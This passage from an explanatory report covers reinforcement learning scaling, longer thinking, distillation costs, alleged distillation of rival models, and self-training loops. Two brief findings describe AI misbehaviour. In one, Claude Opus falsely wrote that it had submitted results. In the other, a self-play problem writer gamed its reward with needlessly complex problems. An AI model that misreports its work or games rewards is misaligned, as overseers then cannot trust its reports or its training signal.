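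Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the second 50,000. They also found that methods differ in their ceilings as well as their speed. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, well beyond the variation of about two points among three identical runs. Raising the limit on output length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, which supports the view that reinforcement learning and longer thinking work together.

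A stronger starting model was worth more than extra reinforcement learning. Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same tendency in Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their error rate L followed

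log L = −k log C + E

where k measures how quickly a model learns and E is a constant for each model. Larger models had a higher k, but the increase slowed above 32 billion parameters. Early in training the 32-billion-parameter model even led the 72-billion one at equal compute, because it could take more steps.

Tan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, both easy and hard. It did little for programming or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A CEG measured on mathematics would therefore overstate how much this training improves a model in general. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, which makes a limited supply of checkable problems less of a constraint. At 100 repetitions the model began to overfit.

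Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, compared pretraining and reinforcement learning directly. Doing this with large language models would be very expensive, so they used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. The score after training followed

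R = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

where pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts human moves, C_RL is the reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. More pretraining helped twice, because it raised both f and g. The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and pretraining therefore depends on how much pretraining the model has already had.

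The fitted law also gives the best way to divide a budget. As the budget grew, the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, and the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%. If language models behaved the same way, the near-equal split in Grok 4 would not be far from this trend. In a partial check on a language model with 1 billion parameters, longer pretraining also led to higher scores and faster gains in mathematics. However, the largest budget in the chess calculation was 10^21 FLOP, about 10,000 times less than it takes to train a leading language model. The result also applies only to a single attempt per puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly helped and more pretraining often helped more, which bears on the separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

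None of these curves is safe to extend very far. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a levelling-off curve and a straight line to two training runs, then nearly doubled the compute, a far smaller increase than Ord's factor of 10,000. The two fits had been almost indistinguishable before the increase. Afterwards, one run stayed closer to the straight line and the other levelled off. Predictions were accurate in mathematics but poor in programming and planning.

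### Comparing many released models

Ruiloba Portilla wrote an August 2026 study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants limits on training compute. The study pooled public results on four tests: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, a broad set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. It sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

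Average scores rose with the number of tokens up to the plateaus mentioned earlier, and in most half-years the run with the most tokens did not have the best score. But these plateaus may not show how any one model's score changes with more tokens, because each token band contains different models, and some weak models write a great deal. In an extreme case from *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive spatial puzzles, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%, so plotting score against tokens for these two models would suggest that more thinking lowers scores.

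The exchange rate has the same problem. Ruiloba Portilla's counts of 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens on GPQA Diamond imply that a tenfold saving in training takes 1.16 OOMs more inference, not the stated 1.4. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since 1.4 OOMs would take about 2.8 million tokens.

Even the exchange rate of 1.16 is uncertain. Each group covers half an order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, so two models from groups ten times apart could differ by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. This range alone allows exchange rates from about 0.8 to 2.3.

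The rate is also in tokens, not FLOP, and how much that matters depends on the sizes of the models. If both groups followed the compute-optimal rule, the smaller models would have 3.2 times fewer parameters, which removes 0.5 OOMs and leaves a rate of 0.66. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took nine times as much training compute as the smaller but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that difference in parameters, the rate would be about 1.0.

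Comparing different models adds a bias of unknown size. Newer models get more from the same training compute, partly because they have learned from the outputs of larger models, and averaging the ten best scores favors them. If the group with less training contains more of these newer models, it needs fewer tokens than it otherwise would. The groups may also mix reasoning models with ordinary ones. The token counts appear to cover a whole run of the test. Spread over GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, they would average about 8,100 tokens per question for one group and 560 for the other, and 560 tokens is about the length of an ordinary answer.

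The gpt-oss models make a fairer comparison because OpenAI released them together. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks. The larger model scored higher at every token count. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. Two effort levels per model are too few to show where either model's score levels off, but the results do show that the trade-off between model size and longer thinking varies by task, even for two closely related models.

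### Where longer thinking fails

Longer thinking helps least when the answer is a fact that the model cannot work out by reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models without web access on three sets of factual questions. More thinking did not consistently improve most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy was about the same.

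Wrong answers often became more common with more thinking. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's error rate rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300, and gpt-oss-20b's rose by 25 points. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Its reasoning would start with a tentative guess, add invented supporting details and end with a confident answer. Two models made fewer errors with more thinking, but mostly because they declined to answer more often.

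Zhao and colleagues attribute the limit to missing information. A model cannot deduce a stranger's birthday from the question, so if the date is not in its parameters, thinking longer will not help. More training data could supply the date. For such questions, longer thinking has a CEG of about 1.

Some thinking can still help a model find what it does know. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that turning reasoning on lets models answer simple factual questions that they almost never get right otherwise, partly because they first recall related facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared a little thinking with a lot. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) showed that reinforcement learning on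 factual questions can also make models better at retrieving stored facts.

On some tasks, more thinking makes a model worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple questions surrounded by irrelevant details. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, while o3's was more stable. Models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning and then went back to the distractions.

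Longer reasoning may not have caused DeepSeek-R1's steep fall. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so the long answers may be the ones in which the model was already confused. When they set the length through the prompt instead, they did not see that fall. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning requested, but when the model chose the length itself, its longer answers were less accurate. Its trouble with the fruit question appeared under both methods, so it is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke failure, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

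The usual drawback of longer thinking on ordinary problems is wasted computation. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six open models and found that, on average, 64% of their thinking came after accuracy had peaked. Most later steps didn't change the answer, and those that did were increasingly likely to make it worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. Past about 7,000 tokens, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong ones to right, and this happened sooner on easy problems. A model that can choose when to stop might avoid some of that harm.

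### What newer models change

Models from late 2026 still gain from longer thinking. According to DeepSeek's figures, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a higher effort setting raises V4.1-Flash's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times the tokens. That is a gain of about 23 points per OOM, compared with 30 for o1 on the AIME, though the tests differ and scores closer to 100% are harder to raise.

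The best models now seem better at matching how long they think to the difficulty of the task. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra thought 2.3 times as long on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 twice as long. Weaker models, such as Qwen3.8-Max, thought almost equally long on both. Raising the effort setting helped only some of the four models tested. GPT-6 Astra's short reasoning is evidence against Ord's forecast that most further gains would need longer thinking, at least on these puzzles. This result does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining and the model's size.

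Harder tasks can still require a lot of thinking. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested agents in simulated experiments where the accepted physics was sometimes missing a mechanism. In those cases, Claude Opus identified the missing mechanism 35% of the time at its default effort, 65% at high effort and 93% at maximum. Length alone was not enough. Qwen3.8 wrote about as much by default as Claude Opus did at maximum effort, but identified the missing mechanism only 38% of the time.

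Maximum effort also caused a new kind of failure. An agent rereads its earlier reasoning at every turn, which uses input tokens. In 33 of 198 maximum-effort runs, Claude Opus used up its allowance of these tokens and then did not submit its results. In 16 of those runs, it wrote that it had submitted them. Neither of these newer studies repeats the factual questions or the fruit puzzles, so it is unclear whether current models still fail on those.

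## Distillation: learning from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach a model to reason, because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. Once one model (the teacher) has learned to reason this way, a developer can train another, usually smaller, model (the student) to imitate it. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from its own search, the student learns from a different model, and its gain depends on compute that someone has already spent on the teacher.

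### What the student copies

One method uses the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters to make each actual token of a text more likely. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The student adjusts its own probabilities to match by reducing

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's. AlphaGo Zero imitated its search with a term of the same form. Suppose a text reads "the meeting is on Tuesday". Ordinary training treats every word other than "Tuesday" as equally wrong, but the teacher's probabilities show that "Monday" was a good guess and "banana" was not. The student therefore gets more information from each token.

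The student can also learn from the teacher's written answers. The teacher solves a set of problems, the developer discards the wrong solutions, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. This requires no access to the teacher's parameters or probabilities, so anyone who can send the teacher questions can do it. However, because the student trains only on the teacher's text, it sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes that the teacher would not make.

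On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student generate the solutions. The teacher computes the probabilities it would have assigned at every token of each attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the information in the teacher's feedback grows in proportion to the attempt's length, while the single reward in reinforcement learning carries the same amount of information however long the attempt is.

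### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the first method as a replacement for ordinary pretraining. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts new text. The student's loss followed

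L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%. Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula cannot reproduce when all its constants are positive.

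A better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises. If the student is small or has little training data, the term in brackets is large, and the rise in g can outweigh the fall in L_T. In the experiments, the student's predictions always moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, not just on their relative sizes.

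Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs are counted. With the usual approximations, the total is

C ≈ 6ND + 2N_T·D + 6N_T·D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. The second term alone equals the first when the teacher is three times the student's size.

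If a developer trains a teacher for only one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues found this unsurprising, since otherwise a model would learn more from an imitation of the data than from the data itself. Distillation can be better if the teacher already exists or will serve several students. Even then, and even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, ordinary training catches up once the student's compute passes a certain amount, which is higher for larger students.

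These results concern the prediction of web text. A reasoning model's solutions can teach a student things that more web text might not.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other was trained without reinforcement learning, on about 805,000 written examples prepared for R1. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with wrong solutions filtered out.

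| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH, 500 questions | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

With 512 solutions per step, the first copy had learned from over 5 million attempts of its own. Even a majority vote among 64 of its answers scored 60.0% on the AIME, well below a single attempt by the distilled copy. The 32-billion-parameter run also probably took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 with 37 billion active parameters, the same number of solutions per step and almost the same number of steps.

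Distillation also worked on models that were too weak to learn much by themselves. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME. But none of the six distilled models matched R1's 79.8%, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored slightly below the one with 32 billion.

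The gains were also uneven across subjects. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, behind GPT-4o at 49.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 65.0%.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared the costs directly in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on a teacher's written answers, and continued with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation:

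| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation improved the model more than reinforcement learning did, using a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised the share of problems the model could solve in at least one of 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* interprets this as an expansion of the student's reasoning potential, but each increase is one problem out of 30. The comparison covered only mathematics and programming, and the reinforcement learning run also benefited from a teacher, because its starting model had already been trained with one.

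### Measurements from 2026

Later work has reduced the compute needed even further. In standard on-policy distillation, the student keeps generating new attempts during training, and the teacher has to process them all. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested a version that generates the student's attempts and the teacher's feedback once, before training starts. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, 100 training steps took 5.0 GPU-hours instead of 56.8, and the paper finds that the results are often better. A developer can also reuse the stored attempts to try other teachers.

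When the teacher is close to the student's size, a step of distillation takes about as much compute as a step of reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes the extra compute as marginal. Its example uses a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Reinforcement learning would run a second 4-billion-parameter model in place of the teacher, so by the usual approximations a distillation update takes about 25% more compute, excluding the compute used to generate the attempts. Distillation steps were still faster in practice because the student learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning. These per-step comparisons exclude the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher.

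The savings seem to depend on having a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, a model given extra information, such as the correct answer, acts as its own teacher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites one such method as using 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. But *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) added four kinds of self-distillation to reinforcement learning for agents, in twelve settings, and found no benefit. Plain reinforcement learning averaged 49.7 and used 837 GPU-hours, while the four combinations scored between 39.5 and 46.5 and used 13% to 19% more GPU-hours.

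### Who pays for the teacher

Qwen3's figure of 1,800 GPU-hours leaves out the teacher's training. The effect of such an omission can be estimated for R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student, assuming that a GPU performs 10^18 useful FLOP per hour:

- **Fine-tuning the student:** The 805,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained on them two to three times over, which takes about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP.
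- **Writing the examples:** This took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP.
- **The rest of R1's post-training:** This took 142,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Pretraining R1's base model:** Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute, so pretraining took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The price ratio also needs a value for the gain. Assume a CEG of 10, Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning models. If the student's own pretraining used 18 trillion tokens, it took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and matching the gain with more pretraining would take another 3.1 × 10^25. The table also gives the ratios for the 1.5-billion-parameter student under the same assumptions:

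| Compute counted | Price ratio, 32 billion parameters | Price ratio, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and fine-tuning only | 0.00023 | 0.0035 |
| Also R1's post-training | 0.0048 | 0.10 |
| Also the pretraining of R1's base model | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| All of these, with the teacher's costs and the examples shared among ten students | 0.009 | 0.20 |

Including the teacher's compute raises the total for the larger student about 400-fold. Distillation still appears to take much less compute than ordinary training for that student, but for the smaller one it now takes twice as much. Dividing the teacher's compute among ten students brings the smaller student's total well below that of ordinary training again. If the assumed CEG were 2 instead of 10, every ratio of distillation compute to ordinary training compute would be nine times higher, and the larger student's ratio would be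 0.8 with the whole teacher included.

The ratio of 0.09 is compatible with the finding of Busbridge and colleagues that distillation never saves compute when a teacher is used for only one student, because they compared two ways of learning from the same kind of text. R1, however, gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning, which takes far less compute than the equivalent pretraining, and its student benefited from that saving.

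The right row to use depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to distil from an existing model can ignore the teacher's training compute, because it has already been used. An estimate of how much compute it took to create a capability should include it, and lawmakers setting a compute threshold have to decide whether to count it. Attributing all of the teacher's compute to one student overstates that student's share, since DeepSeek distilled R1 into six models and also offered R1 itself to users.

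The same calculation applies to Qwen3's tenfold saving. One of its two teachers uses 22 billion parameters for each token. If that teacher trained on all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's pretraining data, its pretraining took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.8 million GPU-hours at the rate assumed above. Distillation saved 16,120 GPU-hours compared with reinforcement learning, so distilling about 300 such students would save as much compute as pretraining that teacher used.

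A measured example comes from *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026), which trained small agents on simulated science tasks. One route first trained a teacher for the task with reinforcement learning. The other used an existing model as the teacher and collected attempts at the tasks to guide its feedback:

| | Teacher trained for the task | Existing teacher |
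|---|---|---|
| Preparation, GPU-hours | 1,169 | 212 |
| Training the student, GPU-hours | 47 | 69 |
| Total GPU-hours | 1,217 | 281 |
| Tasks the student completed | 38.7% | 46.2% |

The first route uses less compute than the other to train the student, but its total compute is more than four times as high. Neither column includes the compute used to train the existing teacher.

### Distilling a rival's model

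A company can also distil a teacher that a competitor paid to train. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). According to the agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation a generally legitimate technique, but allege that these companies broke the developers' terms of use and hid their activity behind proxy services.

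The agencies also allege that DeepSeek used this method to train R1 and V3. If so, the calculation above understates R1's teacher costs, because R1 also had teacher models.

US officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July, at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official's account in a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission.

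Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, too.

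People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne gives no measurement that would settle the question.

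R1's student models learned to reason from 4.3 billion tokens, so billions of tokens from American models could be enough to transfer a valuable skill. But 4.3 billion is only about 0.01% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pretraining data. Output on that scale could account for much of a model's post-training, but it could not replace the pretraining that the student needs first.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model a month before o1 appeared, so it could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can thus improve reasoning without a reasoning model as teacher. The score was still far below the 55.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, although the distilled model started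 from a newer base model.

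## Language models trained on their own checked answers

A developer with the strongest model available has no better teacher to distil from. The model can still learn from its own answers if something separates the good ones from the bad, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The model writes one or more answers to each of a set of problems.
2. A verifier judges them. It may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, or the model itself.
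3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted answers and discards the rest.
4. The improved model goes back to step 1.

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole dataset before it trains, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning updates it continually.

### Two early loops, round by round

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question before answering, and they kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave GPT-J the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on both sets of reasoning, with the hints removed. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

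| GPT-J | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On the common-sense questions, STaR almost matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0%. GPT-3 answered without reasoning first, so part of STaR's gain came from longer answers.

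Progress per round varied by task. On two-digit addition, accuracy rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round with hints, and accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. On school mathematics, accuracy took 36 rounds to reach 10.1%, and ten more rounds with hints added only 0.6 points. By then GPT-J had produced usable solutions to 28.7% of the training problems. A problem that GPT-J never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data, so without hints the loop stops once the model solves no new problems.

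In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family and called their version ReST-EM. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

The largest model gained about 6 points on both tests. On MATH it scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so letting the improved model write the later solutions helped somewhat. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the results worse. Scores on the training problems kept rising in both subjects, which suggests the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

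As in AlphaGo Zero, training moved some of the benefit of extra inference into the model's parameters. The original model scored 44.0% on MATH by majority vote among 64 answers per problem, only about two points more than the trained model scored with one answer.

Singh and colleagues also tested the models outside the training tasks. Training on mathematics or programming did not greatly reduce performance on 23 varied reasoning tasks, and the mathematics-trained model did better on them when it reasoned step by step. Among the models compared on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, only GPT-4 scored higher than the mathematics-trained model. Each round of training restarted from the original model. Continuing from the previous round's model instead gave similar results on the training task but much worse results on a second programming test.

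### The gap between generating and verifying

Filtering helps only if the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 57% of the accepted answers are right, and a model that imitates them can improve by 17 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 80% of both, 40% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them adds nothing.

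Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g it is

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is the average score. The next model's improvement is then at least

gap(f, g) − ε

where ε is the loss from imperfect imitation. These are the same two limits that Anthony and colleagues found in board games.

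An answer key brings new information into the loop from outside. Song and colleagues measured the harder case, in which each model judged its own work. Models from several open families wrote 128 answers to each question and then graded them. The gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering the answers by those grades. The smallest models had no useful gap on mathematics, even though some of their answers were right. With the more reliable grading methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. More pretraining therefore gives this kind of self-training a better starting point and also makes it more effective.

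The gap also depended on the task. Results for three Qwen-2 models were:

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either, so filtering its own answers adds almost nothing on trivia. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but only the largest models could check one. For those models, filtering nearly tripled the share of correct answers.

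Repeating the loop on school mathematics shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds in Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at about the same rate regardless of size. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap allowed because fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the format the test required, so some of their apparent gain did not come from better reasoning.

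The gap grew when a larger model graded the answers and shrank when a larger model wrote them, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Combining different checks also widened the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three ways of grading gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points on their own, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Models that write their own problems

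STaR and ReST-EM needed problems written by people, and ReST-EM overfitted when it had too few. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had the models write the problems too. Each problem was a short Python program that returns "True" for a correct answer, such as a check that some number plus 50,000 equals 174,653, so the Python interpreter could verify every solution exactly.

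They used three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each wrote 25,000 puzzle-and-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. The first round gave a large improvement and the second a small one, so they stopped there. They also trained the largest model on pairs from other models, including OpenAI's Codex:

| Training data for the 2.7-billion-parameter model | Test puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
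|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Verified pairs from the 125-million-parameter model | 15.4% |
| Its own verified pairs | 20.6% |
| Unverified pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| Verified pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

The largest model doubled its score by training on output from a model 22 times smaller. The smaller model was weaker and its output alone would have been of little use, so much of the useful information must have come from the interpreter, which rejected wrong solutions.

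Newer systems also train the model that writes the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them, and earns a reward for each role. The proposer earns the most reward for tasks that are hard but still possible for the solver, and a code executor checks the results. R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains two separate models together, a challenger and a solver. Others have since extended the idea to games and agents, according to *LongZero* (2026).

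*Search Self-play* (2025) points out that these methods draw mainly on what the model already knows. In its own method, the problem writer looks up documents and uses them to establish the correct answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly trains a question writer and a solver from the same base model, with a search engine as the outside source. Such a source could help with factual questions, where a model is barely better at judging its own answers than at producing them.

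The clearest evidence that such a loop can run for a long time comes from formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 200 rounds. Earlier systems had levelled off, which the paper attributes to the problem writer learning to earn rewards with needlessly complicated problems that didn't help the solver. In SGS, the new system, the language model also judges whether each proposed problem would be a useful step towards the theorems it has yet to prove.

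SGS passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, it had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts per problem. The comparison is less one-sided than the model sizes suggest. If the solver tries every unsolved theorem in every round, it has had at least 200 attempts at the hardest ones. If the larger model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, then with equal training data it took about five times as much compute to train as SGS's smaller model, rather than the 96 times implied by their total parameter counts.

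A later system, *CompassPlay* (2026), uses the same 3,323 theorems and separate 7-billion-parameter models to write problems and solve them. It rewards the problem writer when practice on a new problem would change the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as practice on a verified proof of a related theorem. It measures success by the share of theorems solved at least once during training. This measure suits a mathematician who wants proofs of particular theorems, but it is a weaker indication of how the trained model would do on new ones.

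### The price of one round

From the puzzle experiment, Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 22, because the 125-million-parameter model after self-training beat the 2.7-billion-parameter model without it. They put the compute for fine-tuning at about 0.04% of pretraining compute, but did not count the compute for writing the answers.

The smallest model was pretrained on about 260 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 1.25 × 10^8 × 2.6 × 10^11 ≈ 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Its million verified pairs contained 74 million tokens, so training on them once took 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

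The model made 128 attempts at every puzzle, and Haluptzok and colleagues kept at most eight correct solutions. Each kept solution therefore took at least 16 attempts. If every attempt was 74 tokens long, the average for a kept pair, 16 million attempts took about 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP, over five times as much as the training. The true figure must be higher, because many puzzles had fewer than eight correct solutions or none. The paper doesn't give the number of unsolved puzzles, so the table tries several assumptions:

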